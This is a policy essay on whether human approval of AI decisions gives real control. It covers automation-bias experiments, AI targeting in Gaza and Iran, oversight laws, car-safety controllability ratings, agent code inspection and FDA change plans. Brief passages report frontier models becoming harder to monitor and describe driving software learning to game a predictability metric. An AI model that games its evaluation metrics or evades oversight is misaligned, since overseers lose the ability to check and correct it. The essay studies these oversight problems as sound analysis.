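EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) summarises an experiment by the European Commission's research service, in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, who ran the experiment, report that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased.

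These professionals turned down nearly half of the AI's advice, but they rejected fair and biased advice equally often. If approvers overrule right and wrong decisions at the same rate, *c* equals *f* in the formula above, and they reduce errors only if the system is wrong more than half the time. Biased advice corresponds only loosely to wrong decisions, since a biased recommendation may still name a good candidate. Replacing the biased AI with a fair one reduced gender bias, although participants' own prejudices still affected their choices. In interviews, many put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

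### Where people do help

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, experts did tasks from their own field. Five of the nine that did used paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Laboratory research may therefore make approvers look worse than they are at work, though Dratsch's experiment found automation bias in radiologists, who were also experts.

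Field evidence is mixed. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared lists of candidates on a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters' lists were fairer to both genders than lists from the AI alone. More deliberation by recruiters made the outcome fairer still. But *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, cites research across 15 service companies in which managers who more often overruled a job test's results made worse hires on average.

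In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm scores calls about possible child neglect or abuse. An evaluation found that child protection staff overrode many of its mistaken scores. The staff could compare the score with a second source of information, which was what the caller had said.

### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Israel's use of AI in Gaza challenges the view that human approval amounts to control. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six intelligence officers, reported that software called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the officers, approvers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew that around 10% of the names were mistakes. An error rate of 10% would mean that about 3,700 people were wrongly marked.

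The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the software is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues also say that the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect and, citing later Washington Post reporting, that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. Outsiders can't check any of these accounts against the military's records.

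If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders made the main decision before the approval step, when they chose how much uncertainty to accept. An officer who carefully checks each target against a lax standard will still approve many mistakes.

Lavender reportedly marked tens of thousands of people as potential targets, but it falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon because it is decision-support software. The definition that states discussed at the UN in September 2026 also concerns weapons that select and engage targets, so it would not cover such software on its own.

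In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, the extent of AI use is clearer than its effects. American forces used Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System. According to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, which draws on reports in the Washington Post and the Guardian, the system suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, counts more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 after a month.

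NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* reports that people still made the final decisions, and a spokesman for US Central Command said that AI helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that rate does not measure how long anyone spent on each target, because many people can work in parallel and planners may have checked some targets before the war. According to O'Connor, former officials say that the AI largely worked as programmed and that the people behind it may be unable to keep up. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance.

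The worst known incident was a strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day, which killed more than 165 people, according to Iranian state media. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American reporting, says that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that an American cruise missile had probably hit the school. Its sources blamed outdated coordinates from military intelligence. This does not establish that Maven proposed the target. But if the coordinates were out of date, an approver who checked the target against the same records would have found no discrepancy. Checking a recent image would have been more useful than adding a second approval, because public satellite images had shown since about 2017 that the school was separate from the military site next to it.

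Evidence from an earlier conflict doesn't suggest that AI and human approval together make strikes safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early American use of AI in targeting reduced harm in Somalia. Harm to civilians increased after the US began using AI there, although a change in the number or type of strikes could also have caused this.

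### Laws that depend on whether a person took part

Many governments have made human approval a legal safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Of these, 20 restricted decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and 7 required human involvement to be "meaningful".

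Green argues that all three approaches rest on the false assumption that people can reliably oversee algorithms. In London, for instance, police using live facial recognition judged matches to be correct about three times as often as the matches actually were. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and some studies found that they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of an algorithm's output often failed to help, and sometimes made people trust wrong answers more.

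Green's other objection is that a human approver makes a bad algorithm look acceptable. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score is useless unless it changes some sentences, and that its errors then affect those sentences. Approvers also attract blame that belongs to their superiors. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although the department's leaders had chosen the system.

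Green would require agencies to justify in writing both the algorithm and any human oversight, with evidence that the oversight works, and to get public approval before using either. It seems right to put the burden of proof on agencies, even though the evidence since Green's review is somewhat more mixed. The results for the cadets and the recruiters suggest that some approvers would pass such a test.

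Four prominent rules differ in how easily an organisation can avoid them by adding a person.

| Rule | What takes a decision outside the rule | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The decision is not based "solely" on automated processing | The article doesn't specify, but regulators' guidance requires real oversight with authority to change the decision |
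| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "Meaningful human involvement" | Ministers can define this further |
| California's privacy rules of 2025 | Human involvement in the decision | Understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | The score neither dominates the decision nor overrules other conclusions | Nothing specific |

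Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed a loophole in this right in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could refuse to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it hadn't calculated the score.

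Under the judgment, the score's influence matters more than the presence of a bank employee. This is a better test of control, but it is harder to apply. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case, which a rejected applicant would struggle to show without the bank's records.

Under the UK's 2025 law, a decision is fully automated if no person is meaningfully involved, and a token signature doesn't count as meaningful involvement. The same law lets organisations make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people, let them contest the result and offer human intervention, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations therefore have less reason to appoint a token approver. But the protection depends more on people asking for a review after the harm, and Green notes that many will lack the means or knowledge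 to do so.

California's privacy agency sets the most concrete conditions for the human approver, and businesses must comply from January 2027. The agency dropped a provision in earlier drafts that would also have covered software that substantially helps a person decide. The state civil rights regulator's employment rules, in force since October 2025, cover software that merely facilitates a human decision, so an employer can't avoid them by adding an approver.

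### What happened in New York

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, publish the results and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from each group. For example, if the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, women's "impact ratio" is 0.75.

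The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, as *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) quotes it. The city's rules narrowed this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement. An employer that says it weighs the score and a recruiter's opinion equally is therefore exempt. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only 19 audits appeared in the first six months.

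Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found published audits from 18, or under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not tell from outside whether each of the others had not used such tools, had ignored the law, or had decided that its recruiters' involvement exempted it, so they could not determine how many had broken the law.

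The city did little to find out. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 up to June 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found 17 potential cases among the same companies. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints. The city has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

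It is plausible that employers avoided the law by citing a human who had only a nominal role in their decisions, but nobody has shown how many did. The 17 potential violations are not evidence of this, because an employer that used the exemption successfully would not be in violation. Employers can currently claim the exemption without telling anyone, so to find out, the city would have to require them to disclose it and then compare their decisions with the tool's scores.

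### What an approver needs

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* concludes that a nominal human in the loop is weak evidence of oversight unless that person has time, authority and information. The experiments suggest that the person also needs competence, and the way organisations treat refusals suggests that they need a real alternative to approving.

The time an approver has for each decision is the easiest condition for human control to check, and the one an organization is most tempted to cut. A bank employee who has to approve 500 loan decisions in an eight-hour day has about 58 seconds for each. Allowing five minutes per decision would take more than five employees and could cost the bank much of what it hoped to save by automating.

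To check a system's recommendation, an approver needs information from outside the system. The Allegheny staff had information from the call itself, while an approver who sees only a score and the data behind it can check little beyond whether the score was calculated correctly. To detect bias, approvers also need to see results across many decisions. Requiring them to record their own view before they see the recommendation may help, and Green cites evidence that this improves how people work with algorithms.

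A competent approver knows both the subject and how the system tends to fail. The most experienced radiologists caught wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still missed over half of them. According to Green, training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

Formal authority to refuse may not be enough either. The European professionals were free to reject the AI's advice but wanted clearer guidance on when they should. An employee who has to justify every refusal in writing, but not approvals, will probably refuse less often than they think they should.

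Finally, an approver needs an alternative when they refuse. A loan officer can pass a doubtful application to a colleague for a full review. In Matthias's example, a nurse uses a cancer diagnosis program because no pathologist is available. The nurse can refuse the program's diagnosis but has no other to offer, and may approve one they doubt because the patient needs treatment.

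## Whether control can be measured directly

Airport security services test their screeners with software that adds images of guns or knives to X-rays of real bags and records how many the screener reports. A bank could likewise mix known errors into the loan decisions it sends to an approver. If the approver caught 12 of 40, their true detection rate would probably lie between about 18% and 45%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is better evidence of control than the approver's presence. Regulators wouldn't need autonomy as a proxy if they could run such tests cheaply for every system.

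### How car engineers rate control

ISO 26262, the international standard for preventing harm from faults in cars' electronics, has treated control as a separate risk factor since 2011. For each hazard, engineers rate severity (how badly it could injure people), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous) and controllability (how likely people are to avoid the harm). Controllability has four classes, and guidance attached to the standard links three of them to percentages.

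| Class | Meaning | Drivers who can usually avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Fewer than 90% |

A radio that suddenly blares would be rated C0, while steering that swings hard to one side at motorway speed would be rated C3. The three ratings together determine how strict the requirements are for the part that could fail. For the worst injuries in the most common situations, moving from C3 to C1 lowers the requirements by two of the standard's four levels.

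None of the ratings depends on autonomy. A fault in a lane-keeping system, which steers by itself, may be rated C1 if the driver can override it with a light touch on the wheel. A failure of ordinary brakes may be rated C3, even though they do nothing until someone presses the pedal.

ISO 26262's controllability classes depend on a driver. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard's definition of controllability as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the driver". At SAE levels 4 and 5, nobody has to be ready to take over. Engineers could put every serious fault in such a car in C3, the least controllable class, but the rating would then not distinguish a car that can stop safely by itself from one that can't.

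Even with a driver, good evidence takes many tests. By the earlier formula for clean test results, 29 drivers in a row would have to avoid a crash before a manufacturer could be 95% confident that at least 90% of drivers can. The same confidence that at least 99% can would take 299 drivers. Engineers often estimate the class from experience instead. Manufacturers also rate their own cars, and a better class means less work for them.

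### A rating for cars without drivers

Shinde and colleagues, three of whom work for the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, propose a supplementary rating for driverless cars:

$$C = \min(3,\ T + \Delta)$$

*T* rates how well the car can hand control to its own backup system and reach a safe state before a fault causes harm. It runs from 0, where a full backup takes over without interruption, to 3, where the car has no workable fallback. Δ is a penalty for poor predictability, which here means that pedestrians and other drivers can't tell what the car is about to do. The penalty is 0 for the two best predictability classes, 1 for the next and 2 for the worst.

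Suppose a robotaxi reliably pulls onto the hard shoulder when its main computer fails, so *T* is 1. But it often brakes for no visible reason and signals only after it has begun to turn, so Δ is 2. The sum is 3, so the car gets the worst class despite its good fallback. The "min" in the formula only caps the result at 3.

Shinde and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is a choice. They also consider taking the worse of the two classes instead of adding a penalty. The two rules give different results for 4 of the 16 possible combinations, and neither is always stricter.

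| Car | *T* | Predictability class (0 is best) | Result with penalty | Result with worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good fallback, very hard to predict | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Full backup, very hard to predict | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Uncertain fallback, fairly hard to predict | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Predictability needs its own measurements. Shinde and colleagues want to check how far the car departs from expected driving, how clear its intentions are, whether its signals match its movements and how often it jerks or brakes without an apparent reason. The worst of these results determines the class. For clarity, they use

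$$\text{clarity} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log |G|}$$

where *G* is the list of things the car might do and *H* is the observer's uncertainty about which it will be. If a pedestrian thinks turning, stopping and driving on are equally likely, clarity is 0. If the pedestrian gives one of them an 80% chance and the others 10% each, it is about 0.42. A pedestrian who is certain that the car will stop brings it to 1, even if the car then drives on. The score therefore needs the separate check that Shinde and colleagues add, which is whether observers recognise the car's true intention early enough to react.

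This rating measures human control only in a broad sense. A fallback is a limit that people set before use, so *T* fits the definition of control fairly well. But a pedestrian who correctly predicts that a car won't stop can't control the car and can only get out of its way.

The proposal is most useful where it separates what engineers designed a vehicle to do from what it can do on a particular road. A truck may be excellent at pulling onto the shoulder, but it can't do so where parked cars block the way. If the design supports *T* = 1 and tests on such roads support only *T* = 3, Shinde and colleagues would reject the manufacturer's claim for those roads. An autonomy rating would be the same whether or not the shoulder was blocked.

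They also warn developers against using the same measurements to train the car and to prove that it is safe. Software that learns to score well on clarity may commit to a manoeuvre early, which makes it obvious what the car will do but leaves it less able to change course. So a direct measure of control can also be gamed, even if nobody designed the software to do so.

### What an agent's code reveals

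Inspectors can learn something about an AI agent's oversight without running the agent. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) read the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for building agents from language models. Three researchers scored each application on five attributes, mostly by looking for particular settings, and measured how much their scores agreed beyond chance.

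| Attribute | Least autonomous | Most autonomous | Applications rated most autonomous | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Only converses | Can run any code | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Restricted internet, memory and computing power | Open access to the internet and the host computer | 7 | 0.60 |
| Coordination of agents | Fixed in advance | No set end | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 | 0.65 |
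| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 | 0.47 |

Overall agreement was 0.64, which is fairly good for a first attempt. It was lowest for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools that the standard settings don't show.

Only some of these attributes concern autonomy in the sense of acting without human intervention. Restrictions on the environment help people limit harm, and logs help them notice it. Cihon and colleagues call the set a measure of autonomy, but it is also partly a direct measure of control.

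Such an inspection can miss a lot. For example, a developer can set an agent to ask for input after every step but also give it an automatic reply, in which case it may carry on by itself if nobody answers. Applications with several agents are even harder to assess. Cihon and colleagues describe two, Dream Team and GraphRAG, in which one agent needs a person while the others work without one, but they scored Dream Team as never consulting the user and GraphRAG as always doing so.

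Code also can't show what people do with the information they get. An inspector reading Knight Capital's code would have found that it reported errors, but not that staff generally left the reports unread.

The main advantage of inspecting code is that one team can check many applications without running them. Regulators can also use it to find small changes that might help. For example, most developers kept AutoGen's default settings, so safer defaults could improve oversight in many products at once. But inspectors need access to the code, and developers can change the settings after an inspection.

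### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, define control in a way that doesn't require anyone to approve or watch each action. They adapt a theory of moral responsibility, according to which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. For a machine to be under meaningful human control, it must meet two conditions:

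- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. If the reasons or facts were different, it would act differently.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also to understand that others may hold them responsible for those effects.

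A highly autonomous system can meet both conditions. Designers can improve tracking without changing the machine. For example, if an automated car can't deal safely with cyclists, a city could give such cars separate lanes.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that tracking be demonstrable and verifiable, and testers can check part of it by changing one fact at a time. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies without a mistake, but it did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photos. A single photo of a husky in snow would have exposed the problem, which testing on more photos like the originals would have missed. Testers could similarly show a weapon's software the same vehicle with and without a red cross on it.

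Before tests can show whether a system is under human control, someone has to decide whose reasons count and how often the system must respond to them correctly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave both decisions to the context. They suggest that an automated car should follow traffic law but perhaps not its driver's personal reading of that law. A tester who thinks the driver's wishes matter more could conclude from the same results that the car fails.

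Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, consider this question for AI agents. They distinguish immediate reasons, such as the need to brake now, from more distant ones, such as the plan to get home safely. A car can respond perfectly to immediate reasons and still drive in a way that doesn't fit the plan. For an agent that handles dozens of e-mails an hour, they want the user to write down, before the agent starts, rules, values and the conditions under which it should ask a person. The user then inspects what the agent did and revises the instructions.

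This would make tracking easier to test, because an inspector could compare the agent's actions with a document. If a research leader has written that unpublished results are confidential, the inspector can send the agent a friendly request for them. But the inspector would not test rules that the research leader forgot to write down, and some of the worst surprises are likely to involve them.

The tracing condition is also partly testable, since an examiner can question the people involved. It requires the same person to understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where nobody meets it, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. An examiner can test knowledge with questions about the weapon, but it is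 harder to test whether people really accept responsibility, because they know what they are supposed to say.

A system can also meet both conditions and do terrible harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider an indiscriminate weapon under meaningful human control when a commander knowingly uses it in an unlawful attack, because it serves the commander's own reasons. That makes sense for establishing blame, but a regulator who wants to prevent harm would have to specify that the relevant reasons are those in the law.

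Attempts to measure the conditions are at an early stage. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), Suryana and colleagues applied both conditions to interviews with 103 Tesla users. They found that the cars didn't always do what drivers expected, and that drivers didn't consistently follow the rules for using the system. The method helps designers locate failures, but it doesn't produce a score that a regulator could use to set a pass mark.

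*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 24 people in a driving simulator. Participants repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a country road while the automation helped to steer, and in each automated run it steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. In some of these runs, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel throughout, while in others the automation let go when the driver turned the wheel firmly enough. After each run, participants rated from 1 to 10 how much control they had, how responsible they felt and whether the car understood their intentions.

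George and colleagues found that the more the automation's steering conflicted with the driver's, the less the driver felt understood. This suggests that engineers could estimate part of the experience of control from a car's own data. But the drivers' ratings measure how they felt, and whether they avoided a motorcyclist would be better evidence of control. Participants had also been warned that the system might cause collisions, so they were probably more alert than someone an hour into an ordinary drive. The researchers regard their results as preliminary evidence about the method, and say that ways of evaluating meaningful human control remain underdeveloped. Liu and Xu note that people have not agreed on a definition of it.

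### How weights can change a verdict

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, turn these ideas into a number. They score a state's cyber weapon from 0 to 1 on how well the state understands it, can predict its targets, can override it, has time to intervene and can audit it afterwards. Prediction resembles the UN draft's requirement that people be able to anticipate a weapon's effects. The total is a weighted average:

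$$\text{score} = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A$$

The weapon must reach a threshold that depends on the weight for override, *w*, and on π, the chance that its most civilian-looking target is civilian:

$$\text{threshold} = (1-w)\,\pi + w\left(1 - \frac{1}{R}\right)$$

*R* is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. Nayak and colleagues set it at 15, a number that no court has adopted, and describe their weights as illustrative.

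Their example is a weapon that scores perfectly on everything except override, where it scores 0.60. With π at 0.85, it passes narrowly. The following table shows the effect of changing the weight for override and adjusting the other weights in proportion.

| Weight for override | Score | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.920 | 0.867 | Pass |
| 0.30 | 0.880 | 0.875 | Pass |
| 0.32 | 0.872 | 0.877 | Fail |
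| 0.45 | 0.820 | 0.888 | Fail |

The verdict changes at a weight of about 0.31. The weapon and the people who use it are the same on either side of that threshold, and no evidence supports choosing 0.30 over 0.32. A government that wanted its weapon to pass would have a strong reason to argue for the lower weight.

The example also shows a more basic problem with averages: high scores for understanding and auditing can make up for a poor stop button. The earlier formula for averting harm avoids this because it multiplies its factors. Nayak and colleagues recognize the problem and recommend also checking each dimension against its own minimum. The minimum for override would then be about 0.93, and the weapon would fail regardless of the weights.

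The choice of weights doesn't matter when a system scores poorly on every dimension. Nayak and colleagues scored eleven real operations that governments or security companies have attributed to states, including the NotPetya attack of 2017. The overall scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.66, and no operation scored above 0.70 on any dimension, so no choice of weights could have raised one to the threshold of roughly 0.87. A score like this can therefore identify very poor control fairly reliably, but it is less dependable near the threshold.

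Only one system in their case studies passed, an imaginary defensive program with a kill switch and regular outside review. They gave it a score of 0.91. When they had three copies of a language model score the same cases, all three gave it between 0.80 and 0.82, which was too low to pass. The copies agreed closely, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent experts, because copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes.

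This scheme also uses autonomy to select which weapons get a score, since it covers only weapons that choose their targets and actions without a person approving each engagement. It would not measure control over a weapon whose operator approved every target, even if the operator spent only half a second on each.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, reviews in advance how learning systems may change. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a new device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes in it without a new application. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit power to authorise these plans, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later.

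The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that looks for lung tumours in X-rays. Its plan might allow the company to release versions retrained on images from new scanners, provided that each new version finds at least 92% of the tumours in a set of test images and raises no more false alarms than the old one. The plan would not cover using the software to look for tuberculosis as well, so the company would have to go back to the FDA for that change.

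The plan preserves foresight directly by limiting which versions of the software may reach patients, so the FDA doesn't need to know exactly what the software will learn. The limit works the same way whether or not a doctor reviews each result, and therefore addresses the objection about learning, which a rule based on autonomy would not address.

But repeated attempts can make the tests in the plan unreliable. Suppose a retrained version that is slightly too weak has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company tries 20 such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A regulator can reduce this risk by requiring fresh test images and a record of failed attempts.

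A plan also covers the device better than it covers the people who use it. A new version could meet every target while its mistakes become more plausible, so doctors catch fewer of them. The manufacturer would notice only if the plan included tests with doctors.

### What tests leave out

All these measurements cover only the conditions that testers try, which may not include something like the earlier fishing questions. Engineers would also need about 30,000 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a car's fallback fails less than once in 10,000 faults. Shinde and colleagues accept that ordinary tests can't support such claims about rare events and call for supplementing those tests with accelerated testing and other methods. They also warn that both halves of their rating can become wrong, without any visible sign, once a car leaves the tested conditions.

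The degree of human control over AI agents is also changing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found in tests at the UK AI Security Institute that frontier models are generally becoming harder to oversee. A company that moves its agent to a newer model may therefore need a new assessment of control, even if it keeps the same approvals and logs. The agent's autonomy rating would stay the same, so it would take less work to maintain but would not show any change in control.

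### Cost, gaming and error

None of the works discussed here compares the price of these methods, so the costs in the table are rough judgements.

| What the regulator checks | Cost | How someone could game it | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a person approves each action | Low | Appoint someone who approves everything | Misses advisory systems that people control badly |
| How often people catch planted errors or avoid simulated crashes | High | Warn the participants or choose easy cases | Overestimates attention in ordinary use |
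| An agent's code | Low, with access | Change the settings afterwards | Misses how people use approvals and logs |
| A weighted control score | Moderate | Argue for convenient weights | Lets good marks hide a poor stop button |
| A plan for future changes | High at first, lower for each change | Retry until a weak version passes | Misses conditions that nobody tested |

Autonomy's main advantage over direct measures of control is therefore that it costs less to assess. It isn't clearly harder to game, since hiring a token approver is easier than rigging a driving test. Direct measures are more informative when testers choose the cases and keep them secret, but this also makes them more expensive.

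A regulator could screen systems by autonomy, then measure control only in those flagged. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 systems, the autonomy check flagged 150 of the 200 badly controlled systems and 100 of the others. Assessing those 250 directly, at €50,000 each, would cost €12.5 million. It would save the owners of the 100 wrongly flagged systems €10 million in needless precautions, at €100,000 per system. The assessments would save more than they cost only if the precautions cost more than €125,000 per system.

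It also wouldn't find the 50 badly controlled systems that the autonomy check missed, because assessors would never see them. To find those, the regulator would have to assess the other 750 systems as well, for €37.5 million, or €750,000 for each badly controlled system found.

Under ISO 26262, engineers don't have to establish whether drivers can control a fault that can't injure anyone, so fewer faults need testing. A regulator could likewise start with severity and measure control directly wherever a mistake could kill someone, whether the system acts alone or only gives advice. If 100 of the 1,000 systems met that criterion, the assessments would cost €5 million.
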